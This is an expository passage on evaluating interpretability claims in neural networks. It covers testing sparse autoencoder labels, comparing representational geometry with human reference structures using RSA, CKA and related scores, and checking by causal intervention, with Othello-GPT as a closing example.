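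Random negative examples are too easy to reveal that a label is too broad. If a latent fires only on contracts, a judge given the label "legal text" can still correctly reject a random passage about football. *Hard negatives* are passages that resemble those the latent fires on but do not make it fire, such as court judgments in this case. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses passages on which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar direction does. To test the latent rather than its label, we would count how often it fires on passages that resemble legal text but are not legal, such as formal complaints to a shop.

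*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) shows how often labels fail to separate similar latents. Annotators had hand-labelled 722 latents from two small language models using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents, but the annotators' notes suggest that these were not all alike, since some fired in algebra and others mainly on the objects of prepositions.

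McCann therefore proposes a *discrimination score*. For each latent, we find others that tend to fire on the same texts, then collect pairs of passages, one where only the first latent fires and one where only the second does. A judge uses the first latent's description to decide which passage that latent fires on. A description that fits both passages equally well scores about 0.5. With McCann's suggested settings, this takes about 32 times as many calls to the judge as an ordinary score.

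Most of the common labels in this collection concern grammatical number, so latents in general may share labels less often than these did. A shared label may also be accurate for every latent that has it, but it doesn't justify concluding that a model uses one particular latent for plural nouns when 100 others have the same label.

### Rewording the passage

Natural examples of rare concepts are often too scarce to measure recall. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated examples instead. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They did not use a description of the latent, so a bad description could not cause a low score.

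Tian and colleagues tested latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the newly generated passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. People who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to make a latent fire as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples, so the generated passages were a fair test. Only about 6% of these well-labelled latents had low sensitivity, but the researchers had already excluded latents that fired very rarely or did not reliably fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which left about a fifth of the original sample.

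In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to find out why latents drop out. Their autoencoders kept only the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each activation. Among rare latents, which were active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, 64.5% of firings persisted after paraphrasing when $k$ was 32, but only 49.7% when $k$ was 128. A larger $k$ gives each latent more chances to be active, but it also admits many latents with nearly equal scores, which a small change in wording can reorder. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

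The autoencoder's cutoff can therefore cause a miss even when the network's own activation barely changes. Tian and colleagues found that wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues varied width and $k$ separately and found that width made little difference. Huang and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries, so width may still matter at larger sizes.

The correct result of a paraphrase test also depends on the latent's label. Huang and colleagues point out that some latents may be supposed to respond to wording. A latent for the word "plaintiff" should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces the word with "the person who sued", while a latent for legal text should keep firing.

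### Changing the language or script

Translation is a harder test, because it can change every word while the meaning stays the same. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, with a fixed conversion from one to the other. The data were 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, plus paraphrases and unrelated sentences of similar length.

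In Gemma-3-27B, Karne first compared the whole sets of latents that fired at the last token of each sentence. The sets for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlapped by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore seem to follow meaning across languages.

Karne tested the labels on latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic label described content. If the label is right, such a latent should also fire on the other versions of that sentence. The table shows how often these latents did not fire on those versions.

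| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian in Latin script | Serbian in Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

For example, a latent labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In the later layers, misses were clearly more common in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the sentences were otherwise identical. Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training. This explanation fits estimates of what is on the web but is untested.

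The gap between English and Serbian is less certain than the gap between scripts. Karne chose latents that fired on English and Russian, which makes the miss rates look lower for those two languages but not for either form of Serbian. The results were much the same when Karne included latents whose labels did not describe content, which suggests that the problem is mainly the latents' low recall, something any short label would leave out. The dictionaries kept only about 10 to 20 latents active per token, and Chanin and colleagues found low recall in dictionaries that sparse. Karne also notes that a more general latent may fire when the expected one does not, in which case the network may have lost no information.

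A feature can also fail to track a concept when the subject matter changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize* describes latents for whether a question is answerable. These latents transferred inconsistently to new domains, and probes on the original activations outperformed them within a domain.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A good label and a high score don't establish that a latent is one of the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this inference by training autoencoders that could learn very little. In one, the dictionary directions were random and fixed. In another, the encoder was random and fixed apart from its thresholds, so chance largely determined what made each latent fire. In a third, the *soft-frozen* version, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points had to stay at 0.8 or above.

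They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests. One measures how well a single latent can predict a concept such as sentiment or profession; guessing scores 0.5. Another is *causal editing*. For example, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first column is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

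| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Prediction from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the trained version scored 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

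These results show that a good score on such tests is weak evidence that the dictionary learned anything from training. With 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance. The interpretability test also used random negatives, which are easier to distinguish from the concept than hard negatives. Hard negatives might separate trained from random dictionaries more clearly.

But the version that did best, the soft-frozen autoencoder, was only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen autoencoder had plenty of room to learn. The causal-editing result depends on this version, because the autoencoder with fully random directions scored only slightly above 0.5. An edit that changed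 nothing would score about 0.5, since every other fact would stay the same. Across all the comparisons, trained autoencoders were significantly better at prediction from one latent in 21 of 30 cases and at causal editing in 20 of 30.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The results also do not show that any particular label is wrong. If a latent from a random dictionary had high precision and recall for legal text on new passages, it would track legal text, but we would have no reason to think that the network itself uses that latent as a unit.

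Chance matches are easier to rule out if researchers find candidates in one dataset and test them on another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that processes signals from a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They searched for latents in one set of events, tested them in a second, and kept a third for interventions. They also controlled for nuisance attributes and repeated the analysis on dictionaries trained from different random starts. Several latents for properties such as brightness passed these tests, but the part of the model that predicts the neutrino's direction barely used them.

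### What these latents are good for

Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly grade the evidence for a latent's description. Selected examples on which the latent fires are weak evidence. Correct predictions on new positive and negative examples are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a description that distinguishes the latent from similar ones. Most automatic labels have moderate evidence at best, because they are tested against random negatives.

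The survey also explains some of the disagreement about whether latents are useful for classification. One study that favoured latents compared classifiers built on them with classifiers that used only the last token's activation. Another found that the apparent advantage of latents shrank when the competing probe could also combine activations from the whole text. The studies also differed in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

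For a concept known in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when researchers want to explore, or to reuse one set of latents for many questions. Legal text is easy to label, so a probe would probably be the better choice for detecting it. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding distinctions nobody had thought to look for, such as one the model makes between contracts and court judgments.

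## Measuring how much of a concept's structure is preserved

A claim about structure concerns the relations among many cases, while detecting legal text requires only a yes or no for each passage. To test a structural claim, we need the relations people see among the cases, the relations among the model's activations for those cases, and a way to compare the two.

### Building a reference structure

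Some concepts come with coordinates, such as a song's release date or a city's latitude and longitude. Even these need some care, because longitudes of 179° east and 179° west are 2° apart on the globe but 358° apart on a number line.

For colours, the usual reference is CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three numbers so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives about 2.3 as the smallest CIELAB distance people notice under controlled conditions. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) lists other references researchers have used, including similarity judgements, discrete categories and performance on tasks. These references capture different things. For example, CIELAB does not record that people may call teal both a blue and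 a green.

Everyday objects have no agreed coordinates, so researchers ask people to compare them. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person chose the odd one out of three pictures. These judgements cover only a small fraction of the more than a billion possible triples, so the researchers fitted a model to them and used it to estimate how similar any two objects are. A reference like this depends partly on the fitted model.

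A taxonomy can also serve as a reference, but it may be wrong. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a psychological theory that divides morality into three foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and three that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Probe directions for the six foundations did not fall into these two groups, and the most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. The mismatch may come from the models or from the taxonomy, since psychologists also have rival taxonomies, including one with seven domains.

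### How reliability limits the score

People disagree with one another, which limits how well any feature can match their ratings. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for neurons in Pythia models whose activity separates sentences about one concept from other sentences. They counted concepts that shared many of these neurons as similar. In the largest model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words, compared with an agreement of 0.84 among people.

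It is tempting to treat 0.84 as the highest possible score, but two noisy sets of ratings agree less with each other than either does with the structure behind them. Suppose each set consists of that shared structure plus independent errors of the same size, and the two sets correlate at $\rho_{\text{ref}}$. A feature that captured the shared structure exactly would then correlate with either set at $\sqrt{\rho_{\text{ref}}}$, which is about 0.92 if $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.84. If we also measure the feature with noise, and two independent measurements of it correlate at $\rho_{\text{feat}}$, the ceiling becomes

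$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\rho_{\text{ref}}\,\rho_{\text{feat}}}.$$

With $\rho_{\text{feat}}=0.7$, that is about 0.77. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

Researchers check the feature for reliability less often than they check the ratings. Reblitz-Richardson had only 32 sentence pairs to train each direction of 2,048 numbers, and so retrained every probe 200 times on resampled pairs to see how much its direction varied.

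### Six scores for the same four events

To see what the common measures test, suppose the four events A, B, C and D have evenly spaced dates of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a feature places them at 0, 1, 5 and 4. The feature leaves too large a gap after B and reverses the order of C and D.

The simplest score is the *share of ordered pairs kept*, which is five out of six. *Kendall's tau* rescales this so that 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no association and −1 means a complete reversal. If $n_+$ pairs of items have the same order in both structures, $n_-$ have opposite orders and there are $n$ items,

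$$\tau=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{5-1}{6}\approx 0.67.$$

Both scores depend only on order, so moving C from 5 to 500 would change neither. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used tau on US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. They built a time direction by subtracting embeddings of the earliest texts from those of the latest, then compared the order of the speeches along this direction with their true order.

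A *linear fit* tests whether we can recover the dates by shifting and stretching the feature's positions. The best line predicts 0.32, 0.79, 2.68 and 2.21 for the four events, which gives an R² of 0.75. When an activation has thousands of numbers, researchers fit a linear map from all of them to the reference coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark's date probe is one such map.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, ignores the positions themselves and compares the distances between every pair of items.

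| | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance in the feature | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The two rows correlate at 0.59. The distance between C and D is correct although their order is wrong, so the swap affects this score only through their distances to A and B. Distances have no direction, so a feature that put the events at 3, 2, 1 and 0 would get a perfect RSA score even though its tau would be −1. RSA therefore measures whether a feature preserves how far apart events are, but not whether it preserves "earlier than".

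*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares similarities instead of distances. In its linear form, we subtract the average position from every item and multiply the results for each pair. If $K_{ij}$ is this product for items $i$ and $j$ in the feature, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the target,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

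For a one-dimensional feature and target, this score equals the R² of the linear fit, 0.75. With more dimensions, $K_{ij}$ is a dot product and the two scores can differ widely. Loyola and colleagues instead use a similarity that decays quickly with distance, so their scores depend more on close pairs and on the rate of decay. They warn that CKA can change under transformations that leave a model's behaviour the same, and they use it only to compare layers.

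*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's $k$ closest neighbours that are the same in both structures, averaged over all items. With $k=1$, the feature scores 1 if we accept either neighbour when two are equally close. With $k=2$, it scores 0.75, because swapping C and D puts D closer than C to both A and B.

| Measure | Relation it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordered pairs | Which of two items comes first | 0.83 |
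| Kendall's tau | The same, rescaled | 0.67 |
| Linear fit (R²) | Coordinates, after a linear map | 0.75 |
| RSA | How far apart items are, relative to other pairs | 0.59 |
| Linear CKA | Similarity measured from the average item | 0.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which items are closest, for $k=1$ and $k=2$ | 1 and 0.75 |

### Reporting a profile instead of one score

A second feature could put the four events at 1, 0, 4 and 5. It would score the same as the first feature on every measure in the table, but it reverses A and B and has C and D in the right order. A historian interested only in C and D, the two later events, could use the second feature but not the first.

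Takahashi and colleagues found a larger version of this problem in networks that process images. Networks trained to name objects and most networks trained only on unlabelled images had RSA scores of about 0.4 against the human judgements. CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, scored about 0.5. The researchers then hid which object was which and matched the two sets of objects using only the distances within each. To do this, they looked for the pairing $\Gamma$ that minimises

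$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl},$$

where $D$ contains the human distances, $D'$ contains the network's distances, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight with which human object $i$ goes to network object $k$. The best CLIP models matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects to themselves, and some networks trained on labels matched about 10%. Networks trained only on unlabelled images did no better than chance, although some of them grouped objects into broad categories such as animals and vehicles.

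An RSA score of 0.4 can come from broad categories alone or from categories plus finer distinctions. The matching method can settle on a poor pairing, and several networks looked much better when the researchers picked the best pairing found during the search. A simpler way to separate broad categories from finer distinctions is to calculate RSA separately for pairs within a category and pairs in different categories.

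Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) present a more general method in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* They took sentences with 12 known properties, such as tense and the type of relative clause, and learned how to weight differences in these properties to predict the distances between activations. They then shuffled one property at a time and measured how much the prediction got worse. This shows how much each property contributes to the distances at each layer, and therefore why two sentences are far apart.

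A profile of the four-event feature would show that it preserves all four relations between an early event (A or B) and a late one (C or D), as well as the order of A and B. It would also show that the feature reverses C and D and puts B four times as far from C as from A, when the distances should be equal. A useful profile of the time direction in Llama-2 would include scores for the order between decades, the order within decades, and the spacing of years, and would give the same scores separately for songs, films and books.

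### Ruling out accidental matches

There are 24 ways to assign four events to four positions. One puts all six pairs in the right order and three more get five pairs right, so a random assignment has a one in six chance of getting at least five pairs right. A *permutation test* estimates this kind of probability. We shuffle the labels many times, recalculate the score each time, and count how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the real ones.

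A permutation test is especially important for RSA because pairs are not independent. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) used 324 texts, which form 52,326 pairs, but each text appears in 323 of them. A standard significance test would treat every pair as a separate observation. Yuan and Su instead shuffled the texts 1,000 times, moving all the distances for a text together.

A permutation test can also have too few permutations to reach significance. There are only ten ways to split six moral foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest p-value Reblitz-Richardson could have obtained was 0.10, even if the directions had matched the theory perfectly. The failure to find the predicted groups is therefore weak evidence that they are absent.

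A linear map from thousands of numbers can fit any coordinates for a few dozen items, so it has to be tested on items left out of training. If those items belong to groups that were in the training data, the map may still predict them from group membership alone, so a stricter test holds out a whole country or decade. Directions built from example texts need a similar control. Feuerstein and colleagues repeated their method with example texts chosen at random and assigned to "early" or "late" regardless of date, which should give a tau near zero.

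None of this rules out a nuisance attribute or a structure that comes from word patterns, since both survive on new items and disappear when we shuffle the labels. For word patterns, we need a third structure built from co-occurrence alone. Suppose the feature's distances correlate at 0.59 with the reference, and both correlate at 0.7 with distances between simple word vectors. The *partial correlation* between feature and reference, which removes what the word vectors predict, is

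$$\frac{0.59-0.7\times0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}}=\frac{0.10}{0.51}\approx0.20.$$

Word patterns could then account for most of the match. A partial correlation of zero would still not prove that the model represents only those patterns, because a model that represented the reference perfectly would also get a low value if word patterns matched the reference closely enough.

### Colour terms

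*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021), an early study of this kind, compared activations for 18 colour terms with the colours' positions in CIELAB. The activations came from BERT and two related models, all trained only on text. RSA gave a low but statistically significant tau. A linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates did much better than a control with shuffled colours.

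The difference makes sense because RSA uses all of the variation in the activations, including variation unrelated to colour, while a linear map can ignore most of it. So the colour layout seems to be present in these models, but it doesn't seem to be the main thing that organises their activations. Warm colours also matched CIELAB better than cool ones on average.

Loyola and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and thousands of descriptions in several languages. On these descriptions, CKA with CIELAB mostly stayed below 0.2, and it fell by about 80% between the best layer and the last. The scores also depended on sample size. When they cut the English descriptions to 122, to match a set of standard colour chips, the best scores for five models rose to between 0.20 and 0.26.

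In three of those five models, the best layer was layer 0, before any processing of context. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had best scores of 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". This may be because descriptions such as "dark green" and "light green" share a word as well as a hue. The shared word could make their activations similar even if the model had no information about how green relates to blue. Repeating the analysis on pairs of descriptions with no words in common would test this.

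### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark used six datasets, including three of places. They worried that a model might have a separate direction for each country, so that a probe could give every place the coordinates of its country's centre. The map would then come from the probe rather than the model. To test this, they held out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They measured the *proximity error*, which for each item is the share of other items that the probe places closer to that item's true position than it places the item itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for the largest Llama-2 model.

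| Dataset | Items | R² | Error, group in training | Error, group held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

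Holding out a decade from the probe's training data hardly affected its predicted dates for songs, films and books, which is fairly good evidence that the probe doesn't simply add up separate decade directions. Its predicted locations for places got clearly worse when their country was held out. The probe tended to put the held-out country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map in the model, since the model could instead have a hierarchy of group directions that don't follow national borders.

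Their study had no baseline built from word co-occurrence. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, added several, using the same places and historical figures. The simplest averages the *static vectors* of the words in a name. A word's static vector summarises the words it tends to appear near and is the same in every context. Another baseline uses one static vector for each Wikipedia article, so different places called Paris, or different people called Henry, have separate vectors. The table gives results for items with an article vector. The correlations within a country or century measure how well each method orders items once we remove the differences between groups.

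| | Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | Article vectors | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for latitude | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Correlation within countries (latitude) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Median error for places | 3,480 km | 2,448 km | 758 km |
| R² for year of death | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Correlation within centuries | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Median error for year of death | 175 years | 109 years | 84 years |

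For dates, fixed word associations do about as well as the language model once the person's identity is given. A high R² for year of death is therefore poor evidence of anything beyond such associations. Barenholtz also found that averaged word vectors were often enough to identify the emotion in stories that never name it, so studies of emotion need the same baseline.

Barenholtz argues that the model's remaining advantage comes mostly from coarse sorting, since neither method orders people well within a century. The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while a median error of 84 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 125 if the errors are normally distributed. A timeline with errors that large would have a correlation of only about 0.2 within a century, so a correlation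 of 0.12 does not clearly distinguish such a timeline from a set of century labels.

Two other results suggest that Llama-2's activations contain finer detail than labels. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a place's country could linearly predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what the static vectors shared with the activations. When the probe had to predict dates for people from a block of years missing from its training data, it had an R² of 0.19 with Llama-2's activations and below zero with every static method.

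For held-out continents, every method, including Llama-2, had a negative R². This fits the earlier finding about held-out countries, because R² falls when a group of places is predicted in the wrong part of the world, even if its internal layout is preserved. Barenholtz did not test the songs, films and books, so this comparison still has to be made for the time direction from 1950 to 2020.

### Geometry shared across languages, formats and models

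Even if different languages and models arrive at the same geometry, they may not all reflect the same world. Loyola and colleagues measured how similarly models arrange the same colours when people describe them in different languages. Across six models, the average CKA between languages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The match with CIELAB was much weaker, and they conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language more than one of colour perception. The between-language scores are not strictly comparable with the CIELAB scores, because they include only colours described in both languages, and small samples can raise CKA.

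Yuan and Su compared more distant formats by writing 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and the contrapositive, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In five language models, the best RSA score for "same concept" ranged from 0.10 to 0.20, while the score for "same format" ranged from 0.43 to 0.53. Both were highly significant by the permutation test, but similarity between representations tracked format more closely than concept.

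They then averaged each concept over all formats and kept the ten directions along which these averages varied most. Within these directions, GPT-2 XL's concept score rose from 0.100 to 0.317 and its format score fell almost to zero. They compared these ten-dimensional spaces between models by finding the combinations of directions that correlate best, and every pair of models scored above 0.79.

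This is good evidence that the models share something about each concept across formats. But the reference for the concept score only records whether two texts express the same concept, not how different concepts relate to each other. A high score would therefore not show that the models place the contrapositive closer to other rules of logic than to modular arithmetic.

The models' shared geometry could also come from the overlapping kinds of text they learned from, rather than directly from the world. Jalouzot and colleagues compared the property profiles of 43 language models and found that release date and model family were better predictors of similarity than size, while architecture type contributed little. Release date partly reflects changes in how developers train models, so this result fits the idea that similar training produces similar geometry.

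### How text statistics can produce circles and timelines

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how text alone could produce such shapes. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ how common each word is. Simple word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

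$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

Now suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how many months apart they are. January and February then have the same entry as June and July. The strongest patterns in a table with this symmetry are waves. If the slowest wave, with a period of one year, is the strongest, the two main coordinates of month $t$ are proportional to

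$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right),$$

so the months form a circle, in order. Years do not wrap around, so the same argument gives an open curve. The slowest waves give a rough position in time and faster ones add precision, which fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few dimensions were enough to order dates roughly but not to recover the exact years. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

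One test is to remove the statistics that supposedly produce the circle. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding "May" because it is also a verb, still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

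This makes the text-statistics explanation harder to test. A researcher cannot rule it out by showing that a model has rarely seen two items together, because the model may be able to recover their relation from thousands of other words. The theory's proofs also apply only to word embeddings, and a large language model can do things that word embeddings cannot. For example, when the context made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer.

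We can't tell whether a model represents the months or only the pattern of words by tracing the circle to word statistics. Similarity scores can help only where the concept and the word pattern have different structures. They might differ for a song that people constantly mention alongside music from another decade.

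## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the match

If people mention a song alongside music from the wrong decade, the model's answers about it can help us tell whether a feature represents dates or word patterns, but only if those answers depend on the feature. A successful probe doesn't establish that dependence, since the probe may compute something that the network never represents, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see how the output changes.

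### Removing, adding and swapping

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 and $h$ an activation, so that $v\cdot h$ is the activation's position along the direction.

*Removal* sets that position to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

If setting the position along the direction to zero makes Llama-2 worse at dating songs but not at other things, something along the direction was contributing to the dates. If nothing changes, the model may not need the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere, as BERT did with gender. Zero may not be neutral, though. On a time direction, it could correspond to a particular year, so researchers often use the average position instead.

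*Addition* moves the activation $h$ along the direction $v$ by a chosen amount $\alpha$, giving $h'=h+\alpha v$. If the model's answers shift to later years, subsequent layers can respond to the direction. They might not respond to it in ordinary use, because the shift in activation can be larger than any that occurs naturally.

*Swapping* takes a value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the simplest version with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling locations. To swap only the position along $v$ from input $A$ into input $B$, we calculate

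$$h_B'=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

A swap tests a more specific prediction than the other two interventions. If a song from 1975 receives the position of a song from 1995, the model should output "1995", not just any year after 1975.

Removal and addition can give different results for the same feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small artificial network with known features, some of which lay in exactly opposite directions. One latent matched both features of such a pair because the usual measure of a match ignores the sign, but it fired for only one of them because it could not be negative. Removing the latent had no effect on the other feature, but pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction changed that feature strongly and specifically. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 matched latents never fired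 when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly trained one.

### Causal abstraction

To predict the result of every swap, we need a hypothesis about the whole calculation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write such a hypothesis as an algorithm with intermediate values, together with an *alignment map* that assigns each value to a part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

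Suppose we ask a model which of two works came out first. Our algorithm finds the year of the first work, $Y_1$, and of the second, $Y_2$, and names the work with the earlier year. The alignment map places $Y_1$ on the time direction at the last token of the first title. We start with a song from 1975 and a film from 1985, so the answer is the song. Then we replace $Y_1$ with its value from another input, whose first work is from 1995. The algorithm now answers "the film", and the model should too when we replace the song's position on the time direction, at the last token of its title, with the position from the other input.

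*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Say we make 100 swaps and they agree on 80:

| The algorithm's answer | Swaps | Network agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 50 | 32 |
| Stays the same | 50 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The figure of 32 out of 50 is more informative than the accuracy of 0.80, because a network whose answers never changed after a swap would still score 0.50 if all its original answers were correct.

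By the strict definition, a single disagreement shows that the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers accept an approximate match, and the pattern of failures matters more than the total. Suppose that in 17 of the 50 swaps that should change the answer, the new year is within five years of the other work's year, and that 15 of the 18 failures are among these 17. The network then follows the algorithm in 30 of the 33 swaps with a larger gap. In this *partial causal match*, later processing uses the direction to compare dates that are far apart but hardly uses it for close ones. If the failures all involved films, the match would instead be limited to some of the items. We would need a new set of swaps to confirm either restriction, because we chose it to fit the failures.

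The choice of inputs also affects the score. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters regardless of gender, but its prediction for accountants depends on gender. In a sample of only lawyers and painters, swapping gender would not change any predictions, even though the model uses gender for accountants.

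### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, since the rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained without any of the games that open with C5.

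A nonlinear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output changed for one square, and repeated this at each later layer so that the network couldn't restore the original board. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now be the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and extra illegal ones, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone.

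They did the same with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I think this is the most persuasive part of the study, because no game in the training data could have shown the network which moves are legal on those boards.

 

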